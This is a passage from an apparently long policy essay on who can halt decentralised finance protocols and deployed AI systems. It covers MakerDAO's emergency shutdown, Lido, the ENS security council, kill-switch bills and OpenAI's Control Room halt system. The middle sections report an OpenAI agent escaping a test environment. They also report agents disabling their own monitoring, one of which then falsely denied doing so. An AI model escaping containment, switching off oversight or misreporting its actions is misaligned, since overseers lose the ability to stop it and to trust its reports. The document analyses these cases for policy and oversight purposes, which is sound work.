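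Another critique, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one but argues that this reading defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to set the boundaries between groups of voters. It also asks why everyone should have an equal say. If people have a right to take part because their interests are affected, those with more at stake might deserve more power.

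### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, meaning how much the decision would affect their wellbeing. Money counts only to the extent that it affects wellbeing, and strong feelings about an issue don't entitle anyone to extra votes. They consider equal votes fair in national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. But they argue that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes show little respect for people with a great deal to lose, because those with little to lose can outvote them.

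They also have a mathematical argument. Suppose people must choose between options *x* and *y*, and *I*(*x*) measures how well a person does under *x*. Each person's vote has the weight

**weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|**

The function *f* can flatten out as people become better off, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The side with the greater total weight wins, and the weights are the voters' gains and losses. So if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is the option with the larger sum of *f*(*I*) across all voters. People still have to vote, because the weights measure how much the choice matters to each person but not which option they prefer.

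Token weighting would satisfy this principle if tokens measured exposure to harm, but they can be a poor measure of it. Suppose an investor has a diversified fortune of $100 million, including 2,000 MKR worth $3 million. Another 3,000 people have $5,000 each, all of it in Dai. A decision will either halve the value of the investor's MKR or take a tenth of each Dai holder's savings, a total loss of $1.5 million in either case. Let *f*(*I*) be the natural logarithm of wealth, so that losing a given percentage counts equally for everyone.

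| Measure | Investor | 3,000 Dai holders |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in MKR | 2,000 | 0 |
| Possible loss in dollars | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Weight using the logarithm | 0.015 | 316 |

Token weighting lets the investor decide alone. Measured in dollars, the two sides have equal weight. With the logarithm, one Dai holder has about seven times the investor's weight, and all the Dai holders together have about 21,000 times the investor's weight. Those ratios depend on the choice of function, but the Dai holders have more weight than the investor on any measure in which money matters more to people who have less of it.

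Nobody could apply this formula on Ethereum, where anyone can see how many tokens a wallet holds but not who owns it or what else they have. Any rule that gives small holders more weight per token also rewards large holders for splitting their tokens among many wallets. One person with 5,000 Dai in each of 1,000 wallets would look like 1,000 people with modest savings. Only a weight strictly proportional to the number of tokens removes this incentive. This is a serious argument for token weighting, but the tokens counted could just as well be Dai.

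Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for experts. They argue that technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, and that experts can already influence a decision by persuading voters. They allow an exception when everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in what they know. A bug that lets a thief take all the collateral comes close to this, since every honest user wants to stop the theft, so it would be defensible to give the power to shut the system down to whoever is best at spotting bugs. Deciding who bears the losses is different, because MKR holders, Dai holders and Vault owners want different things.

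### The case for leaving it to token holders

MakerDAO's arrangement still had a reasonable defence. MKR holders were supposed to absorb losses first, people used Dai knowing that MKR holders governed it, and anyone who disliked the rules could leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves mention shareholders, who vote in proportion to their shares, as an everyday example of people having power according to their stakes.

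The claim about losses was true in normal operation, but in a shutdown Dai holders bore the shortfall. Those who triggered the ESM gave up tokens, but the amount was unrelated to the damage a shutdown would do to other people.

Consent is also doubtful for people who held Dai through a company. MakerDAO's instructions allowed an exchange to claim the collateral on its customers' behalf, or to keep it and credit them with ordinary money. Many of these customers had probably never read the rules. Even those who had read them could find that the rules had changed, since MKR holders repeatedly altered the threshold and the governance delay. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that joining freely can justify any distribution of power, because people often join when they have few alternatives.

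The freedom to leave is a better argument. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept it as an alternative to a vote only when the group is large and anonymous and the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in complex ways. Dai holders fit that description fairly well. The governance delay also gave them time to sell their Dai, and borrowers time to repay, before an executive vote took effect.

Users could leave before most MakerDAO decisions took effect, but not before an emergency shutdown, the decision that would affect them most. A shutdown through the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) took effect at once, and MakerDAO advised MKR holders to prepare it in secret.

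### Lido's dual governance

Lido has tried to guarantee its users time to leave. Users deposit ether and receive a token called stETH. Lido stakes the ether, locking it up to help secure Ethereum in return for rewards. Holders of another token, LDO, govern Lido. According to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*, only LDO holders can make proposals or vote in favour of them. Lido acknowledges in its *Governance Stack* that the two groups' interests can conflict and that LDO holders could misuse their power to harm users.

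A short, fixed delay wouldn't protect stakers, because all withdrawals of staked ether pass through a single queue with limited capacity. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, a large withdrawal can take weeks or months. LDO holders therefore voted in mid-2025 on a system that lets stakers extend the delay by placing stETH in an escrow contract, and Lido now uses the system.

| Share of all stETH in escrow | What happens to proposals |
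|---|---|
| Less than 1% | They wait at least 3 days, and can take effect 24 hours after that |
| 1% or more | They wait between 5 and 45 days, depending on how much stETH is in escrow |
| 10% or more | None can take effect until all the stETH in escrow has left Lido |

Lido calls the last stage a "rage quit". Until it begins, either side can back down. Stakers can take back their tokens after a minimum of five hours, which rules out flash loans, and LDO holders can cancel the disputed proposal. Once it begins, the stakers in escrow have to leave. Their ether goes to a contract that LDO holders can't control and stays there for another 60 to 180 days, according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*. The wait is a burden, but a much smaller one than the permanent loss of tokens that the ESM required.

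This comes much closer than the ESM to matching power with exposure to harm, because the amount of stETH someone holds is roughly what they could lose if LDO holders turned hostile. But a rich investor with $15 million of stETH as a small part of their fortune still has as much power as 3,000 people who each have $5,000 of it and nothing else.

Stakers' veto power is also limited. They can't make or amend proposals. After a rage quit, Lido enters a "cooldown" in which pending proposals can take effect even if more than 1% of stETH is in escrow again. LDO holders who are willing to wait can therefore still carry out their proposals, and the result applies to the stakers who stayed.

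Lido DAO's *LIP-28*, the 2025 plan for the system, proposed an emergency committee for one year that could turn dual governance off and return full control to LDO holders if five of its seven members signed. Three members worked on Lido, so they would have needed two outsiders to join them. Another committee could carry out a blocked proposal if the system became deadlocked. The plan was meant to protect stakers, but only 108 voters took part in the May 2025 poll on it, all voting with LDO.

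Stakers don't appear to have blocked a proposal so far. The evidence that the system would work comes mainly from two teams that modelled it before launch. They found it worked well under stress if stakers acted in time, a large assumption given how few people usually follow governance.

A similar right for Dai holders would have served one of the ESM's two purposes, protecting against a hostile MKR majority. Dai holders could have delayed the majority's proposal long enough to get out, without anyone having to destroy tokens. The right would not have helped against a thief exploiting a bug, because the thief doesn't need a proposal.

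### The ENS security council

A security council is a small elected or appointed group that can block decisions or disable parts of a system. One of the most closely documented belongs to ENS, the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people use readable names in place of long blockchain addresses. Holders of the ENS token govern it by vote. A participant in *Discussion*, a forum thread about the council, estimated in 2026 that ENS had a treasury of $130 million, protected by at most $20 million worth of tokens. The council is supposed to make it harder for someone to buy enough votes to take the treasury.

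After a proposal passes, it waits two days before taking effect. During that time five of the council's eight members can cancel it. They can't make proposals, edit them or move money. As ENS (2026) describes the rules, members are supposed to act only in certain emergencies:

- The proposal violates ENS's constitution.
- It pays treasury money to someone who gained the right to it through fraud, theft or a flaw in the voting system.
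- It changes core contracts after a vote won through bribery, vote buying or a flash loan, and the council publishes evidence of this.
- It passed only because of votes acquired by means such as fraud, a flash loan or an undisclosed, coordinated purchase of tokens.
- It hands a significant part of the treasury to an account that doesn't answer to ENS.

The council's term ends on 16 July 2028. After that, anyone can remove its power to cancel proposals unless token holders have extended it. Members sign an agreement with the ENS Foundation, a legal body connected to the project, and token holders can remove a member who knowingly exceeds the mandate. According to katherine.eth's *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* (2026), voters ranked 14 candidates and a "none below" option, with votes weighted by tokens. Candidates who lost to that option could not take a seat.

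The draft that led to these rules, *Proposal for a New Security Council*, argues that such a veto is legitimate only if its mandate is public, narrow and accepted in advance by those who hold it. This argument justifies the power by its limits rather than by giving the people affected a say. It is more convincing for a veto than it would have been for the ESM, because a veto leaves users with the rules they already had, while a shutdown would have ended the system they were using. Even so, vetoing an urgent repair could do serious harm.

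ENS's previous council could also do more than cancel votes. A vote takes at least nine days, which is too slow if someone is exploiting a flaw, so nick.eth's *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers* gave the council the power to disable a compromised domain ending or one of the contracts that register names. Token holders can reverse such a step. But the power has no expiry date, and the vote that activated the new council didn't transfer it. The former members will keep it after losing their veto unless token holders remove it separately.

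### Who chooses the guards

The new council came out of a dispute over how much power one person had. In June 2026 ENS proposed renewing the previous council. According to ENS DAO (2026), the binding vote failed, with 1.14 million tokens in favour and 3.86 million against. Nick Johnson, a co-founder known as nick.eth, voted against it. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026) puts his holdings at roughly 3.26 million tokens, about half of all delegated votes. If he used all of them, the remaining votes favoured renewal by almost two to one.

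At the time, ENS was also arguing over a plan to give the ENS Foundation, whose board included Johnson, more control of the treasury. Some council members saw this as a possible takeover. Johnson said he supported having a council but would oppose any member prepared to veto a proposal that didn't violate the constitution. The new framework excluded candidates whose public statements contradicted its mandate and raised the number of signatures needed from four to five. Johnson submitted the proposal to activate the new council and won a seat on it.

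One critic in the forum thread called the result a check "approved by the power it may need to restrain". Johnson's side also had a fair point, since council members who could veto any proposal that moved a lot of money could block policies they merely disliked. Another participant warned that the council would become a "shadow court".

The critics won some changes. Alex Van de Sande, another co-founder, objected that the draft rules wouldn't cover an investor who slowly bought enough tokens to take over. The final rules let the council stop a large transfer of treasury money to an unaccountable account, no matter how the proposer got the votes. Van de Sande and Alex Netto, a prominent critic of moving power to the Foundation, were both elected to the council. But if Johnson refuses to sign, five of the other seven members have to agree before the council can act.

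Pahari and colleagues argue that a veto makes such organisations safer but severely undermines the promise of decentralised governance. At ENS, one person already had about half the delegated votes, so a veto had less decentralisation to damage. The bigger problem was that the same votes could decide who held the veto. ENS could give some of the seats to representatives of people who own names, since they depend on the service whether or not they hold its token. It would then need a way to stop one person from registering thousands of names to win those seats.

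## Who can stop a deployed AI system now

To stop an AI model, someone must be able to cut off the machines, network connections or accounts it depends on. Making someone else stop it takes legal authority. Companies have most of the technical control, so even a government with clear legal authority usually needs a company to carry out the halt. The ESM, by contrast, needed nobody's cooperation once it had enough deposits.

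### Where a halt can act

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Inference is the process of loading the weights onto chips and using them to calculate a response. The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and users send requests to those machines over a network. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, needs inference for almost every step, and it needs passwords or other credentials for the accounts it works in.

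Each of these dependencies is a place to intervene. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls such places intervention levels. The "intervention owner" at each level is whoever can carry out a halt there, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. For example, if an AI company rents its chips, the cloud provider can also disconnect them.

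A halt at any level can be narrow or broad. Salesforce's MuleSoft has developed a switch that can stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The switch blocks the credentials the agent needs.

| Level | Narrow halt | Broad halt | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The data centre's operator |
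| Networks | Block one address for a time | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network providers, or whoever runs the machines at either end |
| Model access | Suspend one account | Stop the model for everyone | The model's operator |
| Agent credentials | Block one request or session | Block a company's whole account | The business that uses the agent |

Broad halts do more collateral damage, because a data centre running the model may also be running a hospital's software. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise looking for the least disruptive halt that would end the incident. Officials would have to find the source of the incident, learn who controlled the right mechanism and how to reach them, and then check that the halt had worked. With the ESM, most of these steps were unnecessary because there was only one contract to call.

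### Why nobody can recall a copied model

The operator of a hosted model can stop it by refusing to run inference, which cuts off every user and every agent that runs on the model. This works even on an agent that has escaped a test environment and reached the internet, as long as its model still runs on the operator's machines. Any programs the agent had already installed elsewhere would keep running.

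Copied weights are a different matter. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and the original operator has no connection to cut. Stopping it completely then requires every host to cooperate. Suppose 100 independent hosts each have a copy, and each is 99% likely to obey a request to stop. The chance that all of them obey is

**0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%**

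If each of the 100 hosts is 95% likely to obey, the chance that all of them do falls to 0.6%. A rule requiring all ten token holders to agree misses most emergencies for the same reason. Some of the hosts that refuse may also be criminals or live in another country. Stopping 99 of the 100 hosts would still help a great deal if the harm depended on the number of copies, but much less if the last copy could be used to make more.

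TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* makes the same point about the law, calling a legal kill switch without technical infrastructure "a declaration rather than a control".

According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that chips should work only with a valid authorisation, a kind of operating licence. Withholding the licence would stop a copied model from running on any such chip. But older chips would be unaffected, and whoever issued the licences could also switch off every other use of the new ones.

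### How fast OpenAI can stop its own models

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. By November OpenAI had a much faster way to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site ifeng, in 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), sets out the steps:

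1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests inference, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses the request.

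The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine rejects every request that Control Room covers until the service is back. OpenAI has accepted more false halts so that it misses fewer necessary ones. That is an easy choice for research, where a false halt mostly wastes computing time, but it would be harder for a service that hospitals or banks relied on.

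Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company is extending it to other research jobs. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with separate ways to take a model offline, so the 35-second figure doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a deployed model.

The figure also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. If staff take two hours to realise that an agent has escaped, a 35-second halt begins two hours after the escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, lists monitoring and containment among the company's main safeguards. But a month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its agents had weakened their monitoring.

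ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both cases. On 3 October an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched past conversations on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that another agent, assigned to migrate a program, had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

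OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Neither agent is reported to have resisted an order to stop, but the danger is that nobody would give one. Control Room blocks requests when it breaks, but everything can look normal if an agent has quietly disabled the alerts. The ESM had a similar weakness, since the majority it was meant to restrain could disable it.

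### The export order of June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to take models offline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a temporary worldwide shutdown.

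The order is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model when the operator is within its reach and complies. But an order to suspend one group's access cuts off everyone if the operator cannot tell who belongs to that group.

According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. MakerDAO's rules had many faults, but anyone could look up the threshold for a shutdown and what would happen afterwards, while Anthropic's customers had no comparable rules.

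### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two reasons for the bill. The first is that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second is that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

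Under the bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it meets three tests:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

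A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget called the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. As drafted, its definitions may also leave out a company that publishes its weights for others to run, though such a system would be the hardest to halt even if the bill covered it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

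Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving people who depend on it to an earlier version or to a backup, which Dai did not have.

The bill counts four kinds of event as incidents:

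- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

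Only the second requires harm. The behaviour OpenAI disclosed in October might well count as loss of control, because the bill also lists subverting a monitoring mechanism as an example. The definition is broad enough to cover fairly trivial failures too, since agents often do things nobody intended. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption presumably ends when a model escapes. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company whose model escaped during a test could argue that the exemption still applies.

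### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary would issue orders through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto an order. The Secretary could therefore halt a system alone, and the advisers would be a poor check if they had all read the same mistaken intelligence report.

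| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| The order arrives | The company must comply, preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has acted |
| Up to 48 hours after the order | The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Up to 5 days after that request | The Secretary decides. No answer counts as a refusal |
| Up to 60 days after the order | The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it |

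A mistaken halt could therefore last a week before the Secretary had to answer, and longer if the company had to go to court. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. Still, acting first and hearing the appeal later makes sense in an emergency if the halt is reversible. Preserving the weights keeps it reversible, whereas a mistaken ESM shutdown would have been permanent.

The bill also requires the government to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. This is sensible, because one of OpenAI's agents lied about removing a monitor.

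Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That would be ruinous for a company with $500 million in revenue, which would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. For a much larger company it might not be enough:

**$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year**

If a system brought in more than that, its operator would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. A shutdown would also cut running costs, so the real break-even point is higher. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a large company more than the fines.

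### What the bill would not have stopped

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the bill, described the power more broadly, saying it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. In the bill, credible risk appears only in the passage on tools that companies might have to keep ready.

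The Commerce Department's action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 helped inspire the bill. The department acted because of what the models could do, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but a dangerous ability isn't on the list of incidents. Unless the models had also done something on the list, such as hiding something or slipping out of control, the Secretary couldn't have used the new power against them, and the government would have had to fall back on export law.

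A reasonable argument for waiting until something has happened is that forecasts of danger are easy to make and hard to disprove, so a power based on them would be easier to abuse. But some disasters leave no time to respond to a first incident. The list partly addresses this by including warning signs such as concealment. It doesn't help if the first sign of trouble is the disaster itself, or if a model complies with a malicious user in testing and the operator releases it anyway.

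The reporting deadline weakens the power further. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so officials might not know there was anything to stop unless they heard about it some other way.

The bill hasn't become law. In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). CSET's guide of 12 November still listed it among proposals, along with a Senate bill, S. 5417, and one from Representative Tom Kean. The German broadcaster DW mentions another bill, from six lawmakers of both parties, that would put requirements on developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would instead pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligent systems.

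### California and the European Union

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included a kill switch. He revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order, N-9-26, gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend shutoff mechanisms for frontier models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise on the work. One of them, the former White House technology official Jason Goldman, said the hardest questions included whether anyone could reliably shut a model down (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

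California published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, adds that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself.

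Letting the company act first is sensible because its engineers will usually know more about the system than state officials. But it can waste time if the company spends hours insisting that the system is under control. The recommendations would at least involve officials sooner than the federal bill would, by cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

Companies would also have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, and someone would have to check. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep getting work. The experts suggested that state officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own.

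For now these are only recommendations. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to write "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which is already law, lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage has an advantage over the American bill's fixed sum because it lets the maximum fine grow with the company.

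But the Commission's power works more like a product recall than an emergency brake. It was designed for use after a regulator has examined a model and found it unsafe. It also applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running elsewhere.

### When a supplier's control counts as a threat

The proposals in Washington and California assume that the company behind a model should be able to stop it. The Pentagon has taken nearly the opposite view of Anthropic, whose model Claude it used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

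TechRound reported in the spring that a federal judge had found the designation was probably retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal court in California ruled against one designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

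The government understandably worries that a supplier could switch off an army's software in the middle of an operation, either over a disagreement or because a hacker has broken into the supplier. Yet the AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to maintain the ability to cut off a customer.

A military could avoid the conflict by running its own copy of a model on its own machines. It would then be the operator, and the supplier could not interfere with the model or stop it if it malfunctioned. Someone in the military would need the means and the authority to stop it. The same applies to any customer important enough to demand its own copy, so a switch held only by the developer would not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

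### Objections to both kinds of switch

Relying on companies to halt their own systems leaves the decision with people who may lose money by halting. It can also delay a halt when an outsider spots the danger first. ControlAI's campaign page *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a hypothetical developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system, where finding the right people and persuading them to act could take hours or days. ControlAI wants governments to have their own switches, partly because an emergency might involve several companies at once, and suggests there could also be an international one.

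Under the American bill, the Secretary would send an order and the company's engineers would carry it out, so the government wouldn't have a switch in that sense. As DW points out, it would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. This arrangement protects against an impulsive official or a hacker who breaks into a government office, but it doesn't help if the company is slow, refuses or has lost control of its own machines.

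A switch in government hands could stop a system without the company's help, but it would be an attractive target. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the strongest version of this objection in its headline. Disaster seems far from certain, but the worry has some basis. If power grids and air traffic control came to depend on a few models, an enemy who gained control of the switch could do great harm by using it. Backup systems would reduce that harm. Separate switches for separate services would also help, though these would slow the response when everything had to stop.

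In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal magazine Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear on the first point, since it names the official. On the second, it allows measures ranging from suspending one account to shutting down a whole system, with proportionality as the only guide to choosing among them. The objection is strongest on the third point, because an unintended goal is enough to allow an order, while a known ability to cause a catastrophe is not.

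TechTarget reports that some companies are adding terms similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors, without waiting for a law. A large business can insist on such terms, but someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can't. Under the federal bill, that person would at best receive a notice that the government had ordered a halt, and only the AI company could petition against the halt.

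## Whether a token-weighted halt would work for AI

The proposals in Washington and California would leave the decision to halt an AI model with an official or with executives at the company that runs it. A token-weighted halt would give that decision to token holders instead. Nobody appears to have given token holders the power to shut down a deployed AI system, so the evidence has to come from the ESM and a few related cases.

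A token-weighted halt has attractions. Suppose a company is running a model that its own safety staff think is dangerous, but the executives want to keep the revenue, and the official who could order a halt hopes to work for them one day. Under a rule like the ESM's original one, holders of about 5% of the tokens could stop the model without asking anyone's permission. If no single person held that many, an official with a grudge against the company could not stop the model alone. Everyone could also look up the threshold in advance.

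No current arrangement for AI has all of these advantages, but each one depended on a feature of Dai that a model running in a data centre may not share.

### Who would carry out the halt

A contract for an AI system could count tokens as the ESM did, but the model would keep running until someone cut it off. Whoever controls the machines can do that easily. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, on stopping a system locally: "You literally unplug a cable."

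An operator could ignore the token holders and keep the AI system running. The holders would then need a court, a regulator or the operator's cloud provider to act for them, so an executive could still delay the halt, and an official might have to enforce it.

A contract could take the operator's money on its own. The operator could lock up a deposit before launch, and the contract could pay it to customers if the model was still answering requests an hour after the threshold was reached. But a contract can't read data from outside its blockchain, so it would rely on an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts. An operator with billions at stake might find it cheaper to bribe whoever runs the oracle than to stop the model.

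### Chips that need several parties' approval

The other way to bypass the operator is to build the halt into the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding two parts to AI chips. A small processor would check the chip's work against a set of rules and could block anything that broke them. A sealed enclosure would reveal tampering and, in the strictest version, permanently disable the chip before an attacker could get around the rules. Changing the rules would require approval from enough parties on a list fixed in advance, and different changes could require different parties.

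Petrie and Aarne designed this mainly so that developers could prove how they were using their chips, for instance under an international treaty, but it could also be used to enforce a halt. If a regulator, some foreign governments and a few independent bodies held keys, a new rule of "run nothing" could take effect once enough of them had signed, even if the operator objected. It would share a weakness with the ESM, because a group with enough keys could approve an update that changed who approves later updates and shut everyone else out.

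Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall a system in which each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. If ten parties held keys and six had to sign to keep the chips running, any five could halt them by not signing. Inaction would therefore make a halt more likely, whereas token holders who ignored the ESM made a shutdown less likely. Missed halts would be rarer, but a network failure could stop every chip at once, and so could five key holders who wanted a ransom.

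This is only a proposal, and it would take years to build. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the parts built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Changing the low-level code on existing chips would be quicker, but on chips without the right protection, an attacker could defeat that code by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks the code's signature.

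The design also does not need tokens. A few named parties with one key each would be enough, and a token vote could control at most one of the keys.

### What customers would be left with

After a shutdown, Dai holders could have claimed a share of the collateral. An AI system has no comparable asset to divide among its users. Its most valuable asset is its weights, and a hospital that used the model to read scans could do nothing with a thousandth of them. Giving every customer a complete copy would let the hospital keep reading scans, but then nobody could halt the model.

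Money is also a poor substitute for a halted AI service. If a firm relies on agents to process its invoices, a refund of the month's fee won't get them processed. The operator could set aside a fund to compensate customers for their losses, but somebody would have to assess each claim, whereas MakerDAO could use one formula for everyone.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a settlement is a backup of the kind mentioned in the AI Kill Switch Act. The backup helps only if it doesn't have the fault that caused the halt, and an earlier version of the same model might well have it. Without a backup, a permanent shutdown would be much harder to justify for an AI service that hospitals relied on than it was for Dai.

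### How quickly different groups act

An AI agent can send thousands of requests while a person is still reading the first alert. Elem and Talmon examined 52 crypto incidents in which someone intervened, and found that the groups with the power to intervene differed greatly in speed.

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain the incident | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a few keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
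| A council or committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community-wide decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The last figure makes voting look more effective than it was, because most of those five cases involved recovering money after someone had already contained the attack or after negotiations with the attacker. Elem and Talmon know of no major protocol that has carried out a full shutdown by governance in the middle of a crisis.

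They also offer a way to weigh speed against the drawbacks of concentrated power. For a single type of incident, it comes to

**expected cost = standing cost + chance of an incident × (minutes to contain it × damage per minute + disruption)**

The standing cost is what a system loses because people distrust whoever can stop it, even if that power goes unused. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an incident that does $1 million of damage a minute. A council that took 75 minutes to stop the system would allow $75 million of damage, and a vote that took three days would allow $4.3 billion. If both halts were equally disruptive, the council would save about $425 million a year on average. Leaving the decision to a vote would make sense only if distrust of the council cost more than that each year.

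Elem and Talmon treat disruption as a one-off harm, arguing that a three-hour pause isn't three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be true of a lending service, but it seems wrong for a hospital that relies on AI. The hospital could perhaps work from paper records for an hour, but after three days it would have to postpone operations. Being able to restart an AI system safely could therefore matter nearly as much as being able to stop it.

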